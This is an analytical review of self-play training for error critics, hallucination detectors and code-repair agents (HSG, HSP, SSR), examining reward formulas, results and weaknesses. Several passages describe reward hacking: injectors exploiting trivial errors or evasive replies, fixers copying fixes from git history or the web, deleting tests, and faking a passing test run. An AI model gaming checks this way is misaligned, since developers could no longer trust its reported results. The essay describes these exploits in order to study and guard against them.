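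Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem if only the verdict earns a reward, as in SPC. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained that way gave 25% of the reasons human experts gave, compared with 37% when the reward also depended on the reasons. Rewarding the reasons required human explanations. *ScalePRM* (2025) instead has a second model review written step checks for faults, including correct labels with wrong explanations. APRM already stores the original of every altered step, so a version with written critiques could also test whether the critic names the part that changed.

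## Hidden errors scored by whether they can be corrected

The Hide and Seek Game (HSG, August 2025), by Zou and colleagues, rewards a critic's explanation if another model can use it to correct the work, so it needs no human explanation for comparison. As in OpenAI's game, the injector ("Sneaky") writes a complete wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and a program checks its final answer. The critic ("Diagnosis") writes a report on the solution, and a frozen third model, the corrector, uses the report to try to correct it. One Qwen3-4B model plays both the injector and the critic.

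The critic sees the reference answer, unlike the critics that Chen and Juneja trained, but the corrector sees neither that answer nor the problem. If the injector writes that 20% of the pencils are broken when the problem says 20 pencils, the corrector can't learn this from the injector's solution, so the critic has to pass it on.

The prompts appear in the *Model Card for Hide and Seek Game (HSG) Framework*, which accompanies the trained model. The critic's report contains encouragement for an imagined student, the error's location and type, the relevant knowledge, and a guiding question. The critic's prompt includes an instruction not to reveal the correct answer. In the card's sample code, the corrector receives only the location and the question.

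### The nested reward

A single formula, applied several times, produces both players' rewards:

R(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

If the main goal scores 1, the secondary goal moves the reward between 0.6 and 1. If the main goal scores 0, the floor of 0.05 keeps the reward between 0.03 and 0.05, so the secondary goal still makes a small difference. The two players' rewards are

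critic = R( R(right verdict, R(format, length)), correction succeeds )

injector = R( R(wrong answer, R(format, length)), R(1 − critic's reward, correction fails) )

The length score is 1 for texts between 50 and 600 units long. It falls to 0.5 at 601 units and about 0.01 at 610.

Suppose the injector misreads 20 pencils as 20 per cent and gets 144 instead of 160, and both players keep to the required format and length. The critic reports the misreading, and the corrector reaches 160. The critic's verdict and the correction both score 1, so it earns 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 1. The injector's secondary score is R(0, 0) = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which gives it 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03) = 0.612. The same calculation gives the other rewards:

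| Outcome | Critic | Injector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution, critic reports an error, correction succeeds | 1.00 | 0.612 |
| Wrong solution, critic reports an error, correction fails | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| Wrong solution, critic accepts it, correction fails | 0.03 | 0.988 |
| Correct solution, critic accepts it | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

An injector whose error is found and corrected still gets more than half of the maximum score. This matters less than it seems, because GRPO only compares solutions within the same group.

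### The hardest of eight solutions

For each problem, the injector writes eight solutions, and the critic and the corrector respond once to each. Suppose one solution is correct by accident and receives a reward of 0.03. The critic finds the errors in six of the others but misses the error in the last, and the corrector repairs five of the six. The mean reward is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The correct solution gets an advantage of −2.30, each repaired one +0.03, the unrepaired one +0.62 and the missed one +1.53. Training therefore pushes the injector away from correct solutions and towards errors like the one the critic missed.

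The program then picks the solution with the highest reward, which here is the missed one, and the critic writes eight new reports on it. The critic therefore trains on the hardest available error, and its reports on the other seven solutions serve only to score the injector.

The critic can learn from these reports even if all eight verdicts are right, when a reward for the verdict alone would teach it nothing. If six reports lead to a successful correction and two don't, the rewards are 1 and 0.6, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. This is a strength of the design, and HSG needs it because a critic that has the reference answer can usually reach the right verdict by comparing two numbers.

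Because it trains on the hardest solution, the critic also gets almost no practice at accepting correct solutions once the injector is trained, unlike Chen's and Juneja's critics. A correct solution earns the injector at most 0.05, so it will almost never become the critic's training example unless all eight solutions are correct. Zou and colleagues do not report how often their critic raises false alarms.

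Training ran for 600 steps on math problems from GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath-TIR. The injector had trouble producing hidden errors at first, so the team gave it a weaker KL penalty (0.01) than the critic (0.04).

### Correction with each model's own diagnosis and with HSG's

For the main test, the finished injector wrote solutions to the test problems of all three collections. Each of five models then tried to correct every solution twice, once using its own diagnosis and once using the trained critic's. The table gives the percentage of successful corrections, with the result for the model's own diagnosis first.

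| Model that corrects | GSM8K | MATH | NuminaMath-TIR | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5 / 80.0 | 40.3 / 52.5 | 42.6 / 66.0 | 42.4 / 66.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 / 82.5 | 37.7 / 51.7 | 38.3 / 63.8 | 41.2 / 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.4 / 83.2 | 38.1 / 53.7 | 47.9 / 60.6 | 45.8 / 65.8 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.6 / 83.3 | 43.9 / 56.5 | 53.2 / 70.2 | 53.2 / 70.0 | 16.8 |
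| GPT-4o | 36.3 / 83.5 | 33.3 / 52.5 | 37.2 / 64.9 | 35.6 / 67.0 | 31.4 |

The gains range from 16.8 to 31.4 points and are largest on the easiest problems, averaging 34 points on GSM8K and 15 on MATH. The five models also end up with similar correction rates. With the trained critic's diagnosis, a 4B model corrects 66.2% of the solutions, and the 685B-parameter DeepSeek V3 corrects 70.0%.

When models give each other feedback, improvement usually depends mostly on the model receiving it. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open-weight models solve problems with feedback from one another. The choice of receiving model explained 77–97% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of model giving the feedback explained only 1–12%. If HSG's correctors hardly differ, though, their success may depend almost entirely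 on the diagnosis. The diagnosis could be an excellent explanation, or it could nearly give away the answer.

GPT-4o also compared the two diagnoses on the 94 solutions from NuminaMath-TIR. It preferred the trained critic's more often than the other model's, but called 59 to 73 of the 94 comparisons a tie. The paper's "win rates" of 10% to 27% are wins minus losses, divided by 94, although the paper describes them as the proportion of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the trained critic's diagnosis.

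### Two cheap tricks

To find out whether the game makes errors harder to correct, Zou and colleagues trained two other injectors from the same Qwen3-4B model. One had no adversary, and the other was trained to get high scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model that rates the quality of answers and was kept fixed. The paper presents the second injector as the approach of Kirchner and colleagues, but that team retrained its verifier every round, so the comparison provides little evidence about OpenAI's game.

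The same five models diagnosed and corrected each injector's solutions to the 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems. Zou and colleagues also counted uses of two tricks that make an error trivial. In a "result shift", the injector keeps the reasoning sound and changes only the final answer, for example "180 − 20 = 160, so 150 pencils are sound". In "explicit contamination", the solution contains an obvious mistake or even a statement that it is wrong.

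| Injector's training | Failed corrections, % | Trivial errors |
|---|---|---|
| HSG | 56.2 | 7.4% of solutions use either trick |
| Fixed rater | 38.5 | 94.6% contain an obvious or admitted mistake |
| No adversary | 27.4 | Nearly half use either trick; 31.9% change the final answer |

An injector without an adversary earns its reward as soon as the answer is wrong, and the easiest way to do that is to solve the problem and change the last number. According to Zou and colleagues, the rater tended to give high scores to solutions that stated their own mistake or that were right at first and wrong later, so an injector trained on those scores learned to state its mistakes. In HSG, neither strategy earns much reward, because the corrector can find the right result in the line above a changed final answer, and the critic can quote a stated mistake.

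This explains why HSG's errors are less trivial, but the tricks don't explain the whole ranking. Almost all of the rater-trained injector's solutions contain an obvious mistake, yet they were harder to correct than those of the injector with no adversary. More than half of that injector's solutions use neither trick, but many of these may contain arithmetic slips, which are still easy to correct.

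The 17.7-point gap between HSG and the rater version, about 17 of the 94 solutions, is probably too large to be chance. But the team kept the training checkpoint with the lowest correction rate, which it describes as the most deceptive one. If the other two injectors were not selected the same way, part of the gap comes from the selection. Also, because one network acts as both injector and critic, a low correction rate could mean that the injector had improved or, if the checkpoint's own critic wrote the diagnoses, that the critic had become worse.

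The error in the model card's only worked example is not very subtle. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle 10 cm long and 5 cm wide. The injector multiplies correctly to get 50, then subtracts 10 and halves the result for no reason, which gives 20.

### The trained critic's advantages in the test

The main test used errors from the same injector that the critic had trained on for 600 steps, while the five other models had not trained on them. The paper has no results on natural mistakes, such as those in ProcessBench, so the critic's gains could partly reflect familiarity with this injector's errors.

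The critic also had the reference answer, and Zou and colleagues don't state whether the untrained models had it when they wrote their own diagnoses. If they didn't, the comparison is unfair, though it is hard to tell by how much. When Cupiał and colleagues gave the answer to the models providing feedback, the share of language puzzles solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. In olympiad mathematics, the share solved, averaged over the ten attempts, rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%. The mathematics result suggests that the answer alone would not produce gains as large as HSG's, although nobody had trained those models to use it.

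HSG's critic, in contrast, gets a higher reward whenever the corrector reaches the reference answer, and the surest way to achieve that is to write the answer into the diagnosis. The prompt forbids this, but a prompt is a weak safeguard when training rewards the critic for ignoring it. Cupiał and colleagues had a language model look for leaks and found them in at most 5% of messages, but the models that wrote those messages had no such incentive. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a stricter safeguard, a program that scans each message and masks any part that reveals the answer. Zou and colleagues report neither a leak rate nor such a filter.

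A critic can also give the answer away without breaking the rule. In the rectangle example, the guiding question is what 10 times 5 equals, which is the whole problem. The corrector can finish by answering 50, without identifying what was wrong with the solution.

Another missing comparison is a second attempt without the critic's help. On the olympiad problems of Cupiał and colleagues, models that revised their work up to ten times without feedback improved on their first attempt by 20.7 percentage points. Their own feedback raised the gain to 24.7 points, and feedback from the best available model raised it to 36.9. GPT-4o corrected 83.5% of the GSM8K solutions with the trained critic's help, but it can solve most grade-school problems unaided, so it might have done as well or better by discarding the wrong solution and starting again.

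### The same reward without an answer key

A critic that needs the reference answer is still useful to a teacher who has the answer and wants to know where a student went wrong. Zou and colleagues mention tutoring as a future application, and the prompt already addresses a student. For problems whose answer nobody knows, the model card's sample code has the same model solve the problem first, then gives the critic that solution as the reference, with a warning that it may contain errors. The paper does not test this workaround. It would probably fail on the problems where a critic is most needed, because a model that cannot solve a problem would supply a wrong reference, perhaps with the same mistake as the solution under review.

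*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on the same two signals, a right verdict and a successful correction, but gave the answer key only to the program that computes the reward. The critic read a balanced mix of right and wrong natural solutions. When it rejected a wrong solution, the solver used the critique to write several new versions, and the program added the share of right answers among them to the critic's reward.

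Tang and colleagues first showed that a critic can become much better at judging answers while barely helping a solver correct them. Supervised training raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B from 51.8% to 80.6% on AIME 2025, but its critiques raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the solver's accuracy after critique to 18.5%, and a further stage that also rewarded corrections raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger reasoning model as both critic and solver, the further stage changed the results by about a point or less on each of three benchmarks. The extra training time could also explain some of the improvement in the weaker model.

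However, RefCritic has no injector, and HSG's critic always had the reference answer, so neither system shows whether training on deliberately hidden errors makes a critic better at finding errors without an answer key. To test this, a researcher could train two versions of HSG's critic without the reference answer, one against the improving injector and one on natural mistakes, and compare them on unseen solutions, including correct ones.

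## Invented facts against a hallucination detector

RefCritic and HSG both depend on mathematics problems with an answer key, but much of what people ask language models to write has none. A summary can't be run like code to see whether it works, and a question about a set of documents can have many good answers. Yang and colleagues built Hallucination Self-Play (HSP, July 2026), an error game for such texts. The injector (their "generator") reads a question and several passages and writes an answer that the passages don't support. The critic (their "detector") reads the same material and lists the unsupported phrases in the answer, or returns an empty list if it accepts the answer.

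The critic judges whether an answer is faithful to the passages, not whether it is true. If a shop's assistant says refunds take five days and the shop's documents give no time frame, the statement is a hallucination even if it is true.

Earlier critics for this task learned from artificial errors that did not adapt to the critic. For *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. It then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, so the document no longer supported the unchanged claim. HSP's injector changes the answer instead of the document, and it trains against the critic.

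### A start from human labels

The critic first learns from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model-written answers, news summaries and texts based on structured data. People marked the unsupported words in each one (*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of critic. The plain critic learned to list the phrases directly from the human labels. The reasoning critic writes out its steps first, but RAGTruth contains no such reasoning, so the untrained model made several attempts at each example, and a program kept those whose list covered every phrase that people had marked. As printed, this rule also keeps attempts that mark far too much, but the resulting critic marked too little and missed about four in ten of the hallucinated answers.

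The injector starts from the same base model, usually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and has no supervised training. Its prompt asks for a plausible but incorrect answer that stays on topic and doesn't copy sentences from the passages.

### One model trains while the other stays frozen

Each round has two phases. In the first, the injector trains with GRPO while the critic stays frozen. The injector answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and have short known answers. The critic judges each answer ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to differ. The injector gets a higher reward the less often the critic flags a hallucination, but no reward if the critic never flags one.

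In the second phase, the frozen injector writes answers for half of the critic's training data. A program scores them with the same reward, using the previous critic, and keeps those with a positive score. For the other half, the base model writes answers with instructions to stick to the passages, and the program filters them against the known answers. The known answers would make poor examples of correct work because they are only a few words long, so the critic could recognise them by their length. The critic then trains with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each phase uses 10,000 examples.

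The critic's reward doesn't depend on which phrases it lists. If an answer gives the wrong year for a chemist's death and the critic flags only the chemist's nationality, the critic still gets the full reward. The team chose this reward because a small injector can't reliably mark which facts it invented.

As in OpenAI's game, the critic could learn to recognise the injector's style, since the base model writes the faithful half of the data. HSP's gains on RAGTruth suggest that the critic learned more than style, since RAGTruth's faithful and unfaithful answers don't come from two separate sources.

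### Two shortcuts and the checks against them

As in the mathematics games, the injector can try to win by giving a correct answer. The program labels everything the injector writes as a hallucination, so the critic would lose reward for judging that answer to be true.

To block this shortcut, HSP requires an answer to pass at least one of two checks before it can earn a positive reward:

- The known answer is missing. A program searches the text for it, and the base model also looks for abbreviations and other names for the same thing.
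- The answer contains a new named entity. A standard language-processing program picks out the names in the question, the passages and the answer, and looks for one that appears only in the answer.

With these checks in place, the injector learned a second shortcut, which was to refuse or write empty replies. An evasive reply doesn't contain the known answer, so it passes the first check, and it makes no false statement for the critic to find. One of HSP's prompts gives the example of a question asking what year the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. An evasive reply names William Crookes and adds that he was active in the mid-19th century. A reply that he died in 1905 counts as a hallucination, since he died in 1919. HSP now uses a list of keywords to catch refusals and the base model to catch evasions, and the injector loses a full point for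 either.

The printed formula gives these rewards:

| Injector's reply | Critic's reports in ten attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or evasion | any number | −1 |
| Passes a check | 3 | +0.7 |
| Passes a check | 10 | 0 |
| Passes a check | 0 | 0 |
| Fails both checks | 3 | −0.7 |
| Fails both checks | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes a penalty for answers that fail both checks, but the penalty disappears in the last row because the formula multiplies it by a difficulty score, which is zero when the critic never reports anything. A true answer that the critic always accepts therefore gets the same reward as a crude invention that it always catches.

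### A true claim that passes and a false one that fails

The checks only approximate the definition of a hallucination. Suppose the known answer is 1919, and the passages state that William Crookes was an English chemist who lived from 1832 to 1919 and that he and Lamy independently discovered thallium.

The injector writes, "The British chemist William Crookes died in 1919." This is true, and the passages support it. But programs that extract names usually include nationalities, and "British" appears in neither the question nor the passages, so the answer passes the second check. If the critic wrongly flags it in one attempt out of ten, the injector receives a reward of 0.9, the highest the formula allows, and the sentence enters the critic's training data as a hallucination.

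The injector might write, "William Crookes, who had been Lamy's student, died in 1919." The passages don't support the claim that Crookes was Lamy's student. But the sentence contains the known answer, and every name in it appears in the passages, so it fails both checks and can't earn a positive reward. If the base model wrote the same sentence when asked for a faithful answer, a filter that only looks for the known answer would keep it as an example of correct work.

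The checks therefore push the injector towards answers that miss the main point or introduce new names. They discourage answers that get the main point right but invent a relation between people or things in the passages, even though readers may be especially likely to trust such answers.

### What happened without the safeguards

Yang and colleagues tested the safeguards with a smaller injector, Qwen3-4B, on 500 questions it had not trained on. They also read ten of its answers from each version of the system to count the genuine hallucinations.

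| Version | Genuine hallucinations among ten answers | Answers with a positive reward, out of 500 | Average reward of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for trivial replies | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| No checks | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |
| Neither safeguard | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

Without the two checks, the rate of genuine hallucinations fell from 90% to 0%. Ten answers are enough to establish a fall of that size, but too few to estimate the full system's rate precisely. If only 60% of its answers were genuine hallucinations, a sample of ten would still contain nine or more about one time in twenty. The difference between nine and seven could easily be chance, so the evidence for the penalty on trivial replies is much weaker than the evidence for the checks. These figures also describe only the training data, and selecting answers that the critic rarely reports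 can raise the share of wrong labels among them.

The full system is wasteful because fewer than one in five answers earn a positive reward. The average of 0.288 means the critic caught the remaining errors in about 71% of its attempts.

The reward of 1.000 doesn't fit the printed formula. With ten attempts, the lowest detection rate above zero is 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.9, and a rate of zero gives no reward. More attempts would raise the maximum reward, but it would stay below 1. All 500 answers can earn exactly 1 only if the critic accepted every one in every attempt and the program gave full reward for a detection rate of zero.

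The ablation therefore probably used a simpler formula, 1 minus the detection rate, without the exception for errors that the critic never catches. That would also explain why the injector settled on true answers, which get no reward under the printed formula if the critic always accepts them. Under the simpler formula, a true answer that fails both checks would get −1, the penalty the paper describes. But a true answer that passes a check, such as the one about the British chemist, would get the maximum reward if the critic always correctly accepts it, so it matters a lot which formula the main experiments used.

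### Results on RAGTruth

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores for RAGTruth's three tasks, and the last three are averages over those tasks.

| Critic | Questions | Summaries | Structured data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning critic, supervised start | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
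| After reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| HSP, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| HSP, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| HSP, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| Plain critic, supervised training | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
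| Plain critic and one HSP round | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |

After three rounds, the reasoning critic scored 4.2 points higher than the version trained with reinforcement learning on human labels. Most of this improvement came in the first round, and the next two added 0.9 and 0.5 points. By contrast, a critic trained against a fixed injector got worse in its second round.

The self-play data consisted entirely of questions and answers, yet the critic gained only 1.4 points on questions and 9.2 on texts from structured data. The team interprets this as transfer from one task to another. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning critic had been far too reluctant to report errors in the structured-data texts, and self-play on any subject might have made it more willing to do so. Its recall on those texts rose from 61.1% to 77.2%, while its precision fell from 88.3% to 86.1%.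 On questions, recall rose by 8.8 points and precision fell by 5.3, which means much of the extra detection came with extra false alarms.

The plain critic, trained on human labels alone without reasoning or self-play, scored 78.9, well above the reasoning critic after all three rounds. One round of HSP raised the plain critic's score by 1.6 points without lowering its precision. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 1.1 points. For a developer who already has RAGTruth's labels, this modest gain over an ordinary trained critic is the more useful result.

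RAGTruth's labels miss many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when independent reviewers rechecked 408 of RAGTruth's answers, the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865. If a critic finds one of the missed errors, it counts as a false alarm under the original labels. This makes the comparison with GPT-4o hard to interpret, because some of GPT-4o's apparent false alarms may be correct detections. HSP's critic was first trained on labels of the same kind, which probably taught it to overlook some of the errors that the human annotators had missed. The effect of the labels can be large. Yu and colleagues found that on the rechecked answers, LettuceDetect, a supervised detector, was correct on 92% of the answers it flagged but found only 23% of the hallucinated ones.

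### Results on other collections

LLM-AggreFact is a broader test. *MiniCheck* assembled it from existing collections of claims that people had checked against documents. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody inserted errors into them, so the test measures how a critic handles natural mistakes. HSP's results come from a cleaned version in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). That paper checked a sample from these collections and three others, corrected the labels of 6.7% of the claims and removed another 9.1% as ambiguous.

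Macro-F1, the measure used here, is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. HSP's critic averaged 84.4 over the eleven collections. The scores for other models in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) average 81.2 for MiniCheck's 7B model, 84.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, 86.4 for GPT-5.2 and 86.8 for FaithLens, an 8B critic.

The cleaned test has only 983 claims, about 90 per collection, so the choice of claims alone moves an average by roughly a point. HSP and DeepSeek-V3.2 are effectively tied. HSP's critic has an advantage on one of the eleven collections, RAGTruth, because it trained on similar examples.

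FaithLens achieved the highest average without an injector that learns. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning and explanations for existing public training data, then filtered the results down to 28,000 examples. They followed this with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for explanations that help an untrained Llama-3.1-8B reach the right verdict. This reward resembles HSG's reward for successful corrections and has a similar weakness, because an explanation can help simply by stating the verdict. Removing it lowered FaithLens's average over twelve collections only from 86.4 to 85.7, but lowered GPT-4.1's rating of its explanations from 90.4 to 84.7. HSP does not give its reasoning critic a comparable reward for good explanations.

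### The supervision that remains

Yang and colleagues write that HSP improves a critic "without external supervision". This is true of the written reasoning, which comes from the model itself instead of from people or a stronger model. The rest of the system depends on several kinds of outside help:

- RAGTruth's human labels train the plain critic and select the reasoning critic's first examples.
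- HotpotQA supplies the questions, the passages and the known answers.
- The program that finds named entities learned from text that people had annotated.
- People wrote the list of refusal keywords and the worked examples that define an evasive reply.
- The base model, which checks for other forms of the answer and for evasions, had already gone through its developer's instruction training.

The known answers are the hardest part to replace. A news summary has no single answer whose absence would reveal an error, so only the check for new names would remain. That check would miss the error in a summary that keeps every name from the article but reverses who sued whom.

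## Bug injection and repair in whole code repositories

Unlike a news summary, a mature software project can usually be checked for errors automatically. Its programmers have written tests, often hundreds of them, and a change that breaks the program tends to make some of them fail. Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) builds an error game on such tests. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, described it in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* in December 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. A single model with 32 billion parameters acts as both the injector (the "bug-injection agent"), which introduces bugs into a real project, and the fixer (the "solver"), which repairs them.

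The earlier code games involve one function or one short program. In SSR, the model works as an agent in a whole repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. It searches the files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the result before deciding what to do next. A bug can involve several files.

Each game starts from a container image, a sealed copy of a repository together with the software it needs to run. The injector receives no description of the project, so it must work out which programming language the code uses, where the tests are and how to run them. The images came from an earlier Meta project, described in *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025). A language-model agent set up repositories and looked for tests that ran and passed, while a second program reused the automatic build instructions that many projects keep on GitHub. Together they produced more than 35,000 images.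 SSR needs no written bug reports, but it still depends on human work, because programmers wrote most of the tests used to decide whether a bug is real. It also depends on Meta's earlier search for repositories whose tests run.

### The five files that define a bug

The injector has to submit five files:

- `test_script.sh` runs the tests that the injector has chosen.
- `test_files.txt` lists the test files that must return to their original state before anyone scores a repair.
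- `test_parser.py` turns the output of the tests into a list with each test's name and result.
- `bug_inject.diff` is a patch, a list of lines to delete and lines to add, that puts the bug into the code.
- `test_weaken.diff` is a patch that deletes or loosens some of the tests that would catch the bug.

The weakening patch imitates a common situation in real projects, where a bug survives because no test catches it. The fixer receives the reversed patch as its instructions, since it shows what the tests required before the injector weakened them.

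In one example from Prophet, a forecasting library, the original test fits a second model that starts from the first model's parameters. The weakening patch deletes the argument that passes those parameters on, so the test no longer checks whether a model can start from them. The fixer can infer which feature the code must support from the reversed patch, which restores the argument.

The injector's prompt forbids it to comment out a test or leave the correct code in a comment, either of which would let the fixer copy the answer.

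### The consistency checks

A program then runs seven consistency checks, which serve as the game's confirmation check. The injector gets a reward of −1 if a bug fails any of them. Otherwise, its reward depends on how often the fixer succeeds.

| Check | Requirement | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | Every listed file exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch touches | Tests that the injector wrote itself, and weakened tests that nobody restores |
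| Parser | It reliably turns the raw output into a result for each test | Results that the program cannot compare |
| Test script | On the original code, it produces more than a minimum number of passing tests | Bugs in code whose tests never worked |
| Size of the bug | The bug patch changes at least a minimum number of files | Very small bugs |
| Effect of the bug | At least a minimum number of tests that used to pass now fail | Harmless changes |
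| Weakening | Some of the tests that the bug breaks pass after the weakening patch | Instructions that have nothing to do with the bug |
| Inverse mutation testing | Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass | Irrelevant edits that make a bug look larger |

Ordinary mutation testing makes random changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. SSR does the reverse, starting with the bug in place and undoing it one file at a time. Without this check, an injector could meet the minimum number of changed files by breaking one and making pointless edits to the others.

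Suppose a shop's software has a file `stock.py`, which counts unbroken pencils, and a file `invoice.py`, which calculates what a customer owes. The injector deletes the line in `stock.py` that subtracts broken pencils and the line in `invoice.py` that adds the delivery charge. One test checks the stock, one checks the invoice, and one places a complete order and checks both figures.

| State of the code | Stock test | Invoice test | Order test |
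|---|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | passes | passes |
| Both files altered | fails | fails | fails |
| Only `stock.py` restored | passes | fails | fails |
| Only `invoice.py` restored | fails | passes | fails |

Restoring either file makes one failing test pass, so both changes contribute to the bug and the program accepts it. If the injector had also changed a file that prints address labels, and no test used that file, restoring it would not change any test result, and the program would reject the whole bug.

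The check also rejects some real bugs. If the injector had chosen only the order test, restoring either file alone would leave that test failing, because the other file would still be broken. Both alterations are real errors, but neither would pass the check. SSR therefore favours bugs whose parts cause failures in separate tests over bugs in which several files break the same test.

Another weakness is that the injector writes the script and the parser as well as the bug. If the parser reported failures that never happened, a harmless change could look like a bug.

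### Instructions, scoring and the deleted history

To build the fixer's task, the program applies the bug patch and then the weakening patch to the original repository. It then deletes the version history and starts a new one from the damaged code. With the old history, the fixer could restore the undamaged files with a single command and learn nothing about repair.

Current models take such shortcuts. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of past problems in public repositories. In 9% of attempts, the model searched the version history for the commit that later fixed the problem, and in 57% it found the fix on the public web. When Jain deleted the history the way SSR does and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

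The fixer's prompt is written as a request from a developer who has improved the project's tests and found that the code fails them. Theरequest is followed by the reverse of the patch that weakened the tests. In the pencil shop, this might show a test that expects 160 unbroken pencils when 180 have arrived and 20 are broken. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, as a user would when reporting a problem. The descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or were all alike, so the team kept the tests as the instructions.

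After exploring the repository, the fixer submits a patch of its own. The program scores it in five steps:

1. It starts again from the original code and applies the bug and weakening patches.
2. It applies the fixer's patch.
3. It restores every test file on the injector's list to the original version.
4. It runs the test script and the parser.
5. It gives the fixer +1 if all the tests pass, including those that the bug never broke, and −1 otherwise.

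Restoring the test files prevents the fixer from cheating by deleting the stock test or changing the expected number from 160 to 180. But tests can also depend on data and settings in other files, and SSR restores only the files on the list.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder trick in a benchmark that ran the tests in the same container the agent had used. A scripted agent could leave the project untouched and still get full marks by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". SSR should be safe from this trick because it rebuilds the code from the patches and takes nothing else from the fixer's work.

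The fixer could also write code that passes the visible tests without solving the general problem, for example by always returning 160. Wei and colleagues did not observe this but recommend keeping some tests hidden in future versions.

### Failed repairs as new bugs

A failed repair leaves a different kind of faulty code, which SSR uses as a second-order bug. For example, the fixer might restore the delivery charge in `invoice.py` but add it once per pencil instead of once per order, so the invoice test still fails. SSR then applies this failed patch on top of the original bug and gives the result to the fixer as a new task, with the same tests as instructions.

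The original task was to replace a missing line, while the new one is to notice that an existing calculation is wrong, which is closer to most real debugging. Wei and colleagues introduced second-order bugs because a fixer trained on deleted code mainly learns to write missing parts from scratch, and bugs in public repositories seldom look like that. The mistakes in second-order bugs are also unintended, like the failed solutions in ATGen.

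The team stopped at second-order bugs because further failures would probably repeat bugs already in the training data. None of its ablations removes second-order bugs, so their contribution is unknown.

### Gains over training on human-written issues

The starting model was a version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A training run used 512 GPUs, of which 448 ran the agents and 64 updated the weights. It lasted 150 steps and covered about 2.5 billion tokens, typically with eight attempts at each task. Wei and colleagues could not scale training further because it became unstable and the model produced gibberish.

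They tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which often require changes to several files. SSR raised the share of solved problems by 10.4 points on the first benchmark (about 52 problems) and 7.8 points on the second (about 57). Both benchmarks give the model a written description of the problem and hide the tests. The gains carried over to this form of task even though the self-play had never included it.

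The team estimates that the difference between two models' scores on the same SWE-bench Verified problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a gap of less than about four points could be chance. The gain of 10.4 points is far larger, but almost any reinforcement learning would help a model that has had none.

A more informative comparison is with a baseline that Wei and colleagues trained on human-written issues and their tests, using the same starting model, settings and container images as SSR. SSR scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. However, successive checkpoints of one run have much in common, so a lead at every checkpoint is weaker evidence than a lead in the same number of independent trials.

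Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's own tasks provide a richer signal than human-made ones. Another possible explanation is that the starting model had already had plenty of practice on human-written issues, so training on more of them may have added little. According to *CWM*, its earlier training included three million records of agents at work, 55% of them on real GitHub issues and the rest on automatically planted bugs. This earlier training also means that SSR does without human-written issues only in the self-play stage, not in the model's training as a whole.

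The other explanation is the quality of the instructions, since human-written issues often leave out something that the tests require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of 138 benchmark problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, even though experts had screened the whole benchmark. If the baseline's training issues had similar flaws, the baseline sometimes lost reward for a correct repair. The fixer in SSR can read the tests, so it always has their full requirements. Training a model on human-made bugs while showing it the tests would help separate this effect from the value of self-play.

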